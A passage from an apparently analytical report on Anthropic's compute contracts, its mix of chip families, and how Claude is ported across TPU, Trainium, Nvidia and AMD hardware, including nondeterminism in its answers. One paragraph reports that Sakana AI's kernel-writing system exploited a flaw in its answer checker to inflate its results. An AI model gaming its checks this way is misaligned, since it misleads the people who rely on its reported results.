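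That figure is also too small for the $213.8 billion to include much of the SpaceXAI contracts, since SpaceXAI will charge $4.3 billion in about six weeks. Cape Fear Advisors attributed $45.8 billion of the year's payments to Anthropic's longer-term commitments. Subtracting that and the conditional $4.3 billion leaves $19.7 billion, presumably for SpaceXAI. A year at nearly the full SpaceXAI fee would cost around $35 billion, so Anthropic may have counted only the months it can't cancel. If so, the $895.4 billion excludes most of the maximum Anthropic could pay SpaceXAI.

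The estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of further TPU capacity, from suppliers including Google, is even less certain. According to Zinner, the final bill depends on how much capacity arrives, its price, how Anthropic deploys it, and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Anthropic left the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

### Why the published totals differ

Journalists and analysts have published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranging from about $518 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because they added up different items and used different versions of the filing.

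| Total | Source | What it seems to include |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Press reports on the June draft | No public breakdown |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus the $125 billion to $150 billion TPU estimate |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus chip leases and probably the TPU estimate |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, Parekh and Downing | Probably the cloud contracts plus all leases that had not started |
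| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, without estimates |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

The $518 billion figure is the hardest to break down. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives almost the same number, but it is unclear whether the two measure the same thing. A total from the start of June would also have used older contract terms, and the SpaceXAI ceiling alone rose by about $75 billion between June and October.

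Kahn's $475 billion consists of $389.9 billion for the four largest suppliers and about $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda. Adding Broadcom's $125.2 billion and the top TPU estimate of $150 billion gives $750.2 billion. This sum is a reconstruction, because Kahn mentioned only chip leases as the additional item, but the phrase "as much as" $750 billion suggests the top of a range.

The $800 billion is closest to the $796.4 billion total of $475 billion in cloud contracts and $321.4 billion in leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by 30 June. Global Data Center Hub took the lease figure from the filing. If that is the right combination, the phrase "TPU and GPU contracts" in Downing's headline is too narrow, because Anthropic's leases also cover buildings and power. The $800 billion could also be the cloud contracts plus the larger Broadcom figure and the top TPU estimate,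 which total $786.2 billion.

Of Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts, only Microsoft's dates from 2025. Anthropic signed the Google contract in March 2026, the Amazon contract in April and the SpaceXAI contracts from May onward. Forlini incorrectly described the $417 billion as a compute deal with various providers that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025.

The most likely explanation is that $417 billion was the total Anthropic had signed after its financial year ended on 31 December. Companies routinely list such later commitments in a note to their annual accounts. The amounts roughly support this, since subtracting Microsoft's $44.9 billion from the $475 billion leaves about $430 billion. Forlini may have made the same mistake with 30 September 2026, describing it as roughly when Anthropic began signing agreements for Anthropic Direct, although Epoch AI had already described leases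 for TPUs and buildings in August.

The November totals are the best available, but they also have gaps. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside the $895.4 billion, which would take the total past $1 trillion. Subtracting the conditional and terminable agreements from the $895.4 billion leaves $681.6 billion, and even that assumes the suppliers deliver.

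The payments also stretch over almost two decades. The 10 November amendment put $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half the money is therefore for capacity that Anthropic may use in the 2030s and 2040s.

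### What the prospectus leaves out

Anthropic has not published how many chips of each family it uses, or how it divides its work and spending among them. It has also withheld the contract prices that would let outsiders estimate the number of chips, and its disclosures leave out some suppliers altogether.

Cape Fear Advisors found four business ties that both sides name, eight that appear only in Anthropic's prospectus, four that appear only in the other company's 2026 filings, and two that appear in neither.

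The clearest omission is Akamai, to which Anthropic committed about $11.6 billion under two project plans. That commitment may grow. *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a warrant, which is a right to buy Akamai shares at a set price. Anthropic earns the later portions of the warrant by committing up to $9 billion more.

Size probably explains most of the silence. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of seven supply contracts with each supplier's revenue. Akamai, Broadcom, SpaceX and Nscale would each get at least 39 per cent of their revenue from Anthropic on this measure, and all four name it in at least one filing. For Alphabet and Microsoft the figures are 4.1 and 2.1 per cent, and neither does. (Amazon is the exception, at 1.5 per cent.)

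Anthropic's prospectus leaves out its deals with Akamai and CoreWeave. The Akamai deal is huge for Akamai but only about 1.3 per cent of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the CoreWeave deal at a reported $6.8 billion, which is smaller still. Including both would barely change the totals, so leaving them out looks more like a judgement about what matters to investors than an attempt to hide suppliers. But nobody can compile a complete list of Anthropic's chips from the prospectus.

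### What share each chip family has

Contract values give a rough idea of which chips Anthropic plans to rely on. The table below counts the Google minimum and the larger Broadcom figure as TPUs, the Amazon minimum as Trainium, and the Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda contracts as Nvidia. It leaves out the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031 and AMD, which has no published price. For the case where the SpaceXAI contract ends early, it uses $28 billion, the middle of the range calculated above.

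| Chip family | All contracts run in full | SpaceXAI ends in spring 2027 | Nscale and Lambda also fall through |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | 44% | 51% | 61% |
| Trainium | 17% | 20% | 24% |
| Nvidia | 39% | 29% | 16% |

Nvidia's share varies most because Anthropic's Nvidia contracts are the easiest to leave or the most dependent on conditions. Anthropic's commitments to TPUs and Trainium are firmer. This fits 22V Research's forecast that Nvidia's share will peak in 2027, though 22V expected custom chips to gain more than even the last column implies.

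Current spending looks quite different. If Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is SpaceX's Customer B, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, half of its total compute spending. That would mean about half the money was going to Nvidia GPUs even before the Microsoft minimum began in November. Nvidia's share of the computing itself was probably lower, because Anthropic says compute under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity.

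Ranking the suppliers by number of chips gives yet another order. Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips and has access to up to a million TPUs, compared with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs under the June terms with SpaceX. But a recent Nvidia GPU does considerably more work than a Trainium2, so chip counts overstate Trainium's importance.

Dollar amounts can't be converted directly into chip counts. In June, SpaceXAI charged about $3,850 per GPU per month. Dividing the October fee by that price gives roughly 800,000 GPUs, but the true number could be well below that if the added GPUs are newer and more expensive, or if SpaceX raised its price. Some contracts also include buildings, power, networking and ordinary processors, while others cover only the chips.

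Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, $110 billion over ten years, is probably too low to cover the full 5 gigawatts on offer for the whole contract. Spread across that capacity, it comes to $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year. In the TPU lease that Epoch AI studied, the debt for the equipment came to nearly $7 billion per gigawatt per year of the lease, before interest, buildings or electricity. Trainium may be cheaper, but probably not by that much. Either most of Amazon's 5 gigawatts will arrive late in the contract, or Anthropic will spend far more than the minimum.

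Epoch AI's study helps separate chips on order from chips in use, though it doesn't estimate Anthropic's mix. Under the TPU lease, lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as racks arrive. Deliveries had begun by August 2026, and Epoch AI expected about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion to be paid out by summer 2027. Even a signed, financed lease for a chip already in production therefore takes more than a year to become working capacity.

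### AMD as a test of the word "uses"

The difference between using chips and ordering them matters most for AMD. It is correct to say in 2026 that Claude runs on AMD's GPUs, but only because Anthropic already uses the MI355X. The statement would still be true if the entire 2-gigawatt order for the MI450 fell through.

The 2-gigawatt order is also conditional. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the November amendment made AMD's commitment subject to "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". The companies had apparently not fully settled the price or who would finance the racks.

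The AMD agreement may be worth about $25 billion. The estimates not included in the $895.4 billion range from $150 billion to $175 billion, exactly $25 billion more at both ends than the range for future TPUs. The difference suggests a separate agreement, which could be AMD's because its price is still open. But this is a guess, and the agreement could be with another supplier.

Anthropic uses chips from all four vendors, but as of late 2026 the public record supports counting only three as large sources. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on each of Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The size of its AMD fleet is unknown, and AMD's importance as a supplier depends mainly on deliveries in 2027.

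## How one model is made to run on four kinds of chip

Anthropic's claim that its chips are fungible could mean any of these things:

- Any chip in the pool can answer any request to Claude.
- Anthropic can place any training run on any one kind of chip.
- A single training run can spread across several kinds of chip at once.

The public record mostly supports the claim about requests. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on several chip families, although it hasn't published which models run on which chips. It has also moved training between families. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had trained earlier Claude models on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs and would train the next one on Trainium2. But choosing a different chip for the next model is much easier than moving a training run to another chip at short notice. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has trained one model across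 several families at once.

### How the chips differ

TPUs and Trainium do most of their arithmetic in systolic arrays, which are grids of simple cells. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes numbers on to its neighbour. Because a number travels through many cells, the chip can read it from memory once and use it many times. But a small or oddly shaped matrix leaves much of the grid idle.

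GPUs have many smaller processors that run thousands of threads (short sequences of instructions) in parallel. Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that each Nvidia chip has more than a hundred of these processors, and each processor has its own units for matrix arithmetic. AMD's GPUs have the same general design. A Trainium3 has only eight cores, but they are much larger. GPUs usually handle irregular work better, while systolic designs use less of the chip for control circuitry.

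Memory matters as much as arithmetic because inference has two stages with different limits. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic sets the speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the parameters again for each token, so memory usually sets the speed. Companies answer many requests together so that they share each read of the parameters, but the chip must still read a separate store of earlier text for each conversation. Peake groups training with prefill because training also processes many tokens at once with the same parameters.

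The table below compares nine chips that Anthropic uses or could receive under its contracts. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The arithmetic column gives each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, the smallest format that all nine chips handle.

| Chip | Arithmetic units | Peak 8-bit petaflops | Memory | Memory speed | Chips in one tightly linked group | Network layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
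| Trainium2 | Systolic arrays | 1.3 | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | 64 | Torus |
| Trainium3 | Systolic arrays | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 64 or 144 | All-to-all, through switches |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Systolic arrays | 4.6 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 9,216 | 3D torus |
| TPU 8t | Systolic arrays | 6.3 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 9,600 | 3D torus |
| TPU 8i | Systolic arrays | 5.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,152 | Boardfly |
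| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Many small processors | 5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | All-to-all, through switches |
| Nvidia Rubin | Many small processors | 17.5 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 72 | All-to-all, through switches |
| AMD MI355X | Many small processors | 5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 8 | Direct links within a server |
| AMD MI455X | Many small processors | 19 | 430 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 72 | All-to-all, through switches |

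Most of the Trainium figures come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* and *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*. The figures for the two TPU 8 chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which gives speeds for 4-bit numbers, and the table halves those speeds. The MI455X's arithmetic speed and memory size are AMD's totals for a rack, as reported by SiliconANGLE, divided by 72. All the speeds are peak speeds, which real work seldom reaches.

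The chips also differ in how much memory bandwidth they have relative to their computing speed. For every trillion 8-bit operations a Trainium2 performs, its memory can deliver about 2.2 gigabytes of data. The figure is about 1.9 for Trainium3, 1.7 for TPU 8i, 1.3 for Rubin, and 1.0 for TPU 8t and the MI455X. By this measure, Trainium is relatively well suited to decode, even though it is slow in absolute terms, and TPU 8t is relatively well suited to training. The MI455X's large memory is a separate advantage in inference.

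It is often better to compare whole systems than single chips. A Trainium3 chip has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that Amazon puts 144 Trainium3 chips in a system, which matches Nvidia's 72-GPU rack at about 360 petaflops.

A large model has to run on many chips that constantly exchange results, so the network layout affects its speed. In a torus, each chip connects only to its neighbours, and each row of chips wraps around to form a ring. The farthest chip on a ring is half the ring away, so in a group of 8 by 8 by 16 chips a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This layout works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in much of training, but it is slow for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks that may be on any chip. Google's Boardfly layout for TPU 8i adds longer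 direct links and cuts the maximum for a group of that size to seven hops.

Tom's Hardware noted that TPU 8i is the first break from the torus since Google's second generation of TPUs. Amazon also dropped the torus with Trainium3. The chip families are therefore becoming more alike for inference, which should make that work easier to move between them. For training, TPU 8t still differs greatly from the rest because it connects thousands of chips in one torus.

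Chips within a family can also need different tuning, so running Claude on four kinds of chip can mean tuning it for considerably more than four targets. Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 with 8-bit numbers but no faster with 16-bit ones (671 teraflops against 667). A job that used 16-bit arithmetic on Trainium2 would gain from the newer chip's faster memory but hardly at all from its arithmetic, unless engineers switched the job to 8-bit numbers. Ironwood lacks the fast 4-bit arithmetic that its successors have. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two further variants, TPU 8i Max for very long inputs and TPU 8tx for confidential inference.

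### The layers of software

Engineers write model code in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. The code lists the model's operations in order, such as multiplying two matrices, applying attention and adding the result to what came before. This code is the easiest layer of the software to move between chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say that PyTorch and JAX code written for Google's Ironwood chip also runs on its eighth-generation TPUs.

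A compiler then turns the list into instructions for a particular chip. It also merges neighbouring operations, so that the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. In Google's newest method for running PyTorch models on TPUs, the software records the model's operations as a graph, converts the graph to a standard format called StableHLO and passes it to Google's XLA compiler, which produces the TPU program.

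Compilers often fail to produce the fastest code for the most important operations, so engineers write kernels for these by hand. A kernel specifies which numbers to load into the chip's small internal memory, in what order, and which part of the chip should process them. Kernels are the software layer that depends most on the hardware.

| Family | Main software platform | Languages for kernels | Communication between chips |
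|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA | CUDA C++, Triton | NCCL |
| AMD GPUs | ROCm | HIP, Triton | RCCL |
| TPUs | XLA | Pallas | XLA, over Google's own links |
| Trainium | Neuron | Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) | Neuron's own library |

AMD designed HIP to resemble CUDA closely, and it offers tools that translate much CUDA code automatically. Moving from Nvidia to AMD is therefore the easiest port to get working, though the ported code won't necessarily run fast. Programmers have to think differently when they use Pallas for TPUs or NKI for Trainium, because those chips don't organise work into thousands of threads.

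Engineers must also decide how to split the model across chips. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte (Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size). Storing the parameters alone would take at least seven Trainium3 chips, four TPU 8i chips or three MI455X chips. A split that works well across four chips may work badly across seven, so engineers need a new plan for each chip family.

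The last layer handles communication between chips. After each chip has computed its part of one of the model's layers, the chips have to combine their results before the next layer can start, so small delays add up. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a case where Google merged two small exchanges between TPUs into one. This saved about 80 microseconds in each of 58 layers of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, or about 4.6 milliseconds per pass through the model. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a saving of that size would be worth having.

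Improvements like this don't always carry over to a new chip. Google also moved one kind of exchange from Ironwood's main cores to its SparseCores, auxiliary units that are good at moving data. Throughput rose by 4 to 14 per cent in tests with long prompts. But in TPU 8i, the next chip in the same family, Google replaced the SparseCores with a new unit for combining results, so its engineers will presumably have to redo that work.

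### Moving attention to another chip

A language model uses an operation called attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key stored for each earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, s. The model turns each score into a weight by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all the tokens, then uses the weights to average another set of stored lists, called values.

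The obvious method is to compute all the scores first. A prompt of 8,000 tokens has up to 8,000 × 8,000 = 64 million scores in each of the model's many parallel "heads". At two bytes per score, the scores for one head would take up 128 megabytes, the whole on-chip memory of a TPU 8t.

FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing the scores by working through the keys in blocks. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of the weights e^(s−m), where s is each key's score, and a running sum of the values multiplied by those weights. If a new block contains a larger score, m′, the kernel multiplies both sums by e^(m−m′) before adding the block's terms. At the end, it divides the weighted sum of the values by the sum of the weights. The result is the same as ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

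This algorithm works on all four families. An engineer who ports it from an Nvidia GPU keeps the mathematics and changes most of the rest:

1. The engineer first runs plain attention through the new chip's compiler. This gives a slow version to check the fast one against.
2. The blocks have to change size. Each small processor in a recent Nvidia GPU has about 228 kilobytes of fast shared memory, while each Trainium3 core has 32 megabytes, over a hundred times as much.
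3. The work needs a new division of labour. On Trainium, the engineer assigns matrix multiplication to one engine, the search for the largest score to another and the exponentials to a third. The data also has to lie in the on-chip memory in the direction the systolic array expects, which can mean transposing the keys.
4. The kernel must fetch the next block while it works on the current one, and the best way to do this varies even between GPUs. Fast Nvidia kernels often assign some threads to fetching and others to arithmetic. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HipKittens*, found that this works poorly on AMD's chips, which reserve registers (the fastest storage) for the fetching threads that those threads barely use. Their AMD kernels have two groups of threads take turns at fetching and computing.
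5. The engineer then adapts the kernel to the way the model is split.

The last step, spreading the model over several devices, can be awkward. Ibarra and colleagues describe how engineers did this with Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on eight TPU devices (each Ironwood chip counts as two). Each device gets four of the model's 32 query heads, but the model has only two sets of keys and values, so each set has to be copied to four devices. For busy periods, the engineers added a second arrangement, in which each device handles attention for different requests and keeps both sets for those requests. The model's 512 experts remain spread over all eight devices.

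Getting this one model to run well on the new software took "hundreds of engineering hours". That is months of work for one person, a small effort for a company of Anthropic's size, but it built on years of earlier work on TPU software. Google was also on its third approach to connecting TPUs with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Its first approach had problems with low-level tuning and with how vLLM stores keys and values.

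Ibarra and colleagues then compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, running the same model with 8-bit numbers. At 20 tokens a second per user, each Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens a second, about 5 per cent more than either Nvidia GPU. Before adjusting for price, the Nvidia chips processed more at most other speeds. Users also waited longer for the first token on Ironwood. With 256 requests in progress, the average wait was 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

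So a well-tuned port can bring a TPU level with a GPU of the same generation, and which is better depends on how quickly the customer needs an answer. The result comes from an early version of the software, which Google's engineers helped to tune, and from a model that isn't Claude. But it probably understates what Anthropic can do on TPUs, because much of the difference between chips comes from how much work has gone into the software, and Anthropic has worked with TPUs for years. Google, for example, has long run prefill and decode on separate groups of TPUs in its own services, but the software it offered outsiders did not yet do this well.

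### What the orchestration layer does

Compilers and kernels let Claude run on several kinds of chip, and Anthropic's orchestration layer selects among them. Forlini compared this layer to an "intelligent router" and quoted Anthropic's statement that it took "years of significant investment to build". The description doesn't specify how fast the software can shift work between chips or how much of it can be shifted.

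A system like this probably makes two kinds of decision. The first is placement, or how many copies of each Claude model to load on which chips. Placement can't change from one second to the next, because loading a large model takes time and somebody must already have compiled and tested it for that chip. The second is routing, or which copy handles each request. Routing can be almost instant, but only among copies that are already running.

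Both have limits unrelated to the chips themselves. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud generally expect their data to stay there, and some need it to stay in a particular country. The minimum-spend commitments also give Anthropic a reason to use certain chips first.

### Why sorting the work raises output

An invented example shows what good placement can gain. Suppose a company has 100 chips of type A and 100 of type B. Every job requires one prompt to be read (prefill) and one answer to be written (decode). In an hour, one chip can do either of the following:

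| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts read | 15 | 4 |
| Answers written | 5 | 4 |

Type A is better at both reading prompts and writing answers. If the company treats the types as separate pools, each pool must read as many prompts as it answers. In pool A, 25 chips read 375 prompts an hour and the other 75 write the answers. In pool B, 50 chips read 200 prompts an hour and the other 50 write the answers. Together, the pools finish 575 jobs an hour.

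The company can complete more jobs by comparing how much reading each chip gives up to write an answer. A type A chip could read three prompts in the time it takes to write one answer, while a type B chip could read only one. Type B therefore has a comparative advantage in writing, even though it writes more slowly. If all 100 type B chips write, they produce 400 answers. Of the type A chips, 45 then read 675 prompts and the other 55 write 275 answers. The total is 675 jobs, 17 per cent more from the same chips.

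Complete specialisation would be a mistake, because if every type A chip read prompts and every type B chip wrote responses, the company could read 1,500 prompts but finish only 400 jobs. The right assignment depends on the mix of work, so a good orchestration layer has to keep adjusting it.

The gain comes entirely from the difference in ratios. If type B could read 12 prompts or write 4 answers, both types would have the same three-to-one ratio and sorting would achieve nothing. The ratio of memory speed to arithmetic speed varies by about a factor of two across the chips in the specifications table. If the example used a twofold difference, with type A reading 10 prompts instead of 15, the gain would fall to 12.5 per cent. This is a crude estimate for real chips, but it suggests that sorting raises Anthropic's output by roughly a tenth rather than half.

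Moving jobs between chips also adds work. In the example, about 400 jobs start on type A and finish on type B, so the company has to send each conversation's stored keys and values from one to the other, perhaps in a different format. If that wasted more than about 15 per cent of total output, the company would do better with separate pools. Vendors split prefill from decode within their own product ranges, and Nvidia announced a chip, Rubin CPX, specifically for prefill. Across vendors, it is usually simpler to keep each job on one family of chip, for example by sending requests with long documents to one family and short chats to another.

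Tom Brown's remark about matching workloads to hardware fits this picture well, since a perfectly fungible pool would have nothing to gain from sorting.

### One training run on several kinds of chip

Mixing chips is much harder within a single training run. In the usual method, each group of chips works on its share of the data. All the groups then combine their corrections to the parameters before any of them starts the next step, so the faster groups have to wait for the slowest.

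Suppose the work in each step is split equally between 100 fast chips, which need one second for their half, and 100 slow chips, which need two. Each step then takes two seconds. The fast chips could have done all the work in that time, so the slow chips add nothing. Engineers can fix much of this by giving the fast chips two-thirds of the work, which cuts the step to 1.33 seconds, but they then have to measure speeds accurately and keep rebalancing. The two kinds of chip also still need a way to exchange data, since each vendor's communication software works mainly with its own hardware.

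*H2* (Tang et al., 2025) describes a system for training a model on more than 1,000 chips of different makes, which gives each kind of chip the part of the model that suits it. With a 100-billion-parameter model, the system outperformed training on separate, uniform clusters by up to 16 per cent, presumably because, as in the comparative-advantage example, each kind of chip did the work it was relatively best at.

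Anthropic has little reason to train one model across its main chip families. Its Trainium chips are in Amazon's buildings and its TPUs are in Google's or Fluidstack's, so a mixed run would have to send huge amounts of data between companies' sites. Each family also has enough chips to train a model without the others. Semafor reported that Amazon designed Project Rainier to train one model across several buildings. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one network and train across more than a million.

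Reinforcement learning allows a looser, more practical kind of mixing. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the results are mostly text and scores, which are small enough to send anywhere. One family of chips could therefore produce the attempts while another updates the parameters. Google designed its latest chips around a similar division, with TPU 8t for initial training and TPU 8i for sampling and serving. The updated parameters must still be sent regularly to the chips producing the attempts, and small differences in arithmetic between the chips can disturb the training. Even so, a mixed pool of chips could plausibly help with Anthropic's research as well as its customers' requests.

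### The work of tuning, and who does it

Even for inference, Anthropic still has to tune each new model several times. Brown called this a "huge cost" in 2025 and said Anthropic was the only lab that designed for more than one chip. He also said that most of it comes at the start, after which the company can "reap the benefits". The TPU work on Qwen3.5 gives this some support, since Ibarra and colleagues expect most of the existing kernels to carry over to Google's new software and later models to take less effort. However, some of the tuning has to be redone whenever a vendor changes its hardware or Anthropic changes the design of Claude.

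Models can also become tailored to a chip, because designers choose the number of attention heads, the size of the matrices and the number format partly to suit the hardware used for training. According to Semafor, if Anthropic keeps training on Trainium, its models will probably run most efficiently on Trainium too. The software may still allow Anthropic to move to other chips, but its models will lose more speed when it does.

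Skilled people are another constraint, because few AI researchers know how chips work at the lowest level. According to Brown, Anthropic hired engineers who can reverse engineer the instruction set of Nvidia's GPUs (the basic commands the chips execute), which Nvidia tries to hide. Amazon agreed to open Trainium's instruction set to Anthropic, which Brown described as a key benefit of switching. Soon after Anthropic's founding in 2021, Amazon lent the company's engineers a first-generation Trainium for a weekend, and one of them found a compiler flaw that was slowing it down.

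This scarcity is easing, because AI models can now do much of the work. Kernels suit them well because a program can check a kernel's output against a slow, correct version and then time it, so a model can try thousands of variations without human help. Progress on the standard test has been fast. In early 2025, *KernelBench*, by Ouyang and colleagues, introduced a set of 250 tasks for Nvidia GPUs and found that the best models matched the speed of ordinary PyTorch in fewer than 20 per cent of them. A year later, *CUDA Agent*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported kernels faster than those of PyTorch's own compiler on all tasks in the two easier levels and 92 per cent in the hardest.

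Results on other chips matter more for Anthropic, since models have seen far more CUDA code than code for Trainium or TPUs:

- On TPUs, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23 per cent on average. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.
- On Trainium2, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AccelOpt*, raised a set of kernels from 45 to 59 per cent of the chip's peak speed with an automated system built on language models.
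- Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) produced correct versions of 160 basic PyTorch operations on three hardware platforms, and Meta said that it cut development time from weeks to hours.

KernelEvolve is the closest published parallel to Anthropic's situation, because Meta uses it for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and its own chips. There is also evidence from Anthropic, whose performance engineers used to give applicants a take-home test in which they optimised a program for a simulated AI chip. Hume (2026) wrote in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human results within the two-hour limit, so the team had to replace the test. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

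Some caution about reported speedups is reasonable. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct dramatic claims for its kernel-writing system after outsiders found that the system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked its answers. Speeding up one operation also speeds up the whole model by much less. In Google's case, a 23 per cent gain for one kernel became a 1 per cent gain overall. Somebody also still has to check that the complete model behaves properly on the new chip.

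The vendors will benefit from the same tools. SiliconANGLE reported that AMD plans to use Claude widely in its own software development, especially for ROCm. Better AMD software would make AMD's chips easier to use for Anthropic, but also for every other buyer. As kernels become easier to write, Anthropic will be able to leave any one vendor more easily, but its years of work on portability will give it less of a lead over rivals.

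## Whether Claude gives the same answers on every chip

Two chips can load the same Claude model from the same file and still give different answers. How much this matters depends on the kind of sameness a customer needs:

- Identical bits: both chips compute exactly the same numbers, down to the last binary digit, and so write the same text.
- The same distribution: every possible answer is as likely on one chip as on the other, although two particular answers may differ.
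- The same quality: Claude gets the same average test scores on both chips, whatever it writes.

For chips to be interchangeable, Claude must have nearly the same probability of giving each possible answer on all of them. Most customers don't need bit-for-bit identical results, because Claude normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently even on one chip. Equal test scores aren't enough, because Claude could keep its average score on a new chip while refusing dangerous requests less often.

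Some jobs need output that is identical bit for bit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of companies in finance, healthcare and law that must replay a model's exact response for an audit.

### Why the bits differ

Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result depends on the order of the steps. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. So in bfloat16:

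- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Each number in a matrix multiplication is the sum of many products, and different chips add them in different orders. This can change which token the model chooses. Suppose the score for one token is 256 plus four ones, and the score for its rival is 258. If a chip adds the ones to 256 one at a time and rounds each sum back to 256, the rival wins. Adding the ones together first gives 260, which beats the rival. Real scores are usually much smaller, but they can be close enough for rounding to matter.

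The rest of the answer can then diverge, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run with the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent compared with 46.64 per cent for "know".

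Real chips add numbers more precisely than in the example with 256. Their matrix units usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, and most of the error comes from rounding the results back to 16 bits between kernels, according to *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026). Adding the numbers in a different order changes the 32-bit total only slightly, but sometimes enough that it rounds to an adjacent 16-bit value.

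Engineers can't remove all of these differences by matching software settings. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU. With the vendors' own software, more than 90 per cent of the 15,552 results differed between the two chips. Fixing the order in which the chips combined blocks of the calculation didn't help, because their matrix units add numbers differently inside each block. The results all matched only when the chips added the products one at a time, which is far too slow for a real service.

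### Copies of the same chip also disagree

Identical chips don't guarantee identical answers either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers asked Qwen3, an open Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always took the most probable token, but they still got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

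The answers differed mainly because the number of requests the server was processing together varied. Kernels often add numbers in a different order when that number changes, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The same problem affects TPUs. The researchers got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting the kernels to use a fixed order, but in a separate speed test their best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

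A fair comparison of two chip families therefore has to establish whether answers differ more between the families than within one of them. Cooper and colleagues tested three generations of Nvidia GPU, again always taking the most probable token. At least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test. On a single type of GPU, changes in the batch usually altered 6 to 25 per cent of answers. These measures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers three GPUs at once, but changing the chip clearly added variation.

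Cooper and colleagues also measured how easily a token flips by comparing the scores of the two leading tokens on a logarithmic scale. For about 1 per cent of tokens, the gap was 0.1 or less, meaning that the leader was at most about 10 per cent more probable than the runner-up. Changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below x was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Only a shift toward the rival can flip a token, which halves the chance. The probability of a flip at any one token is then roughly:

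p = ½ × ρ × 0.063

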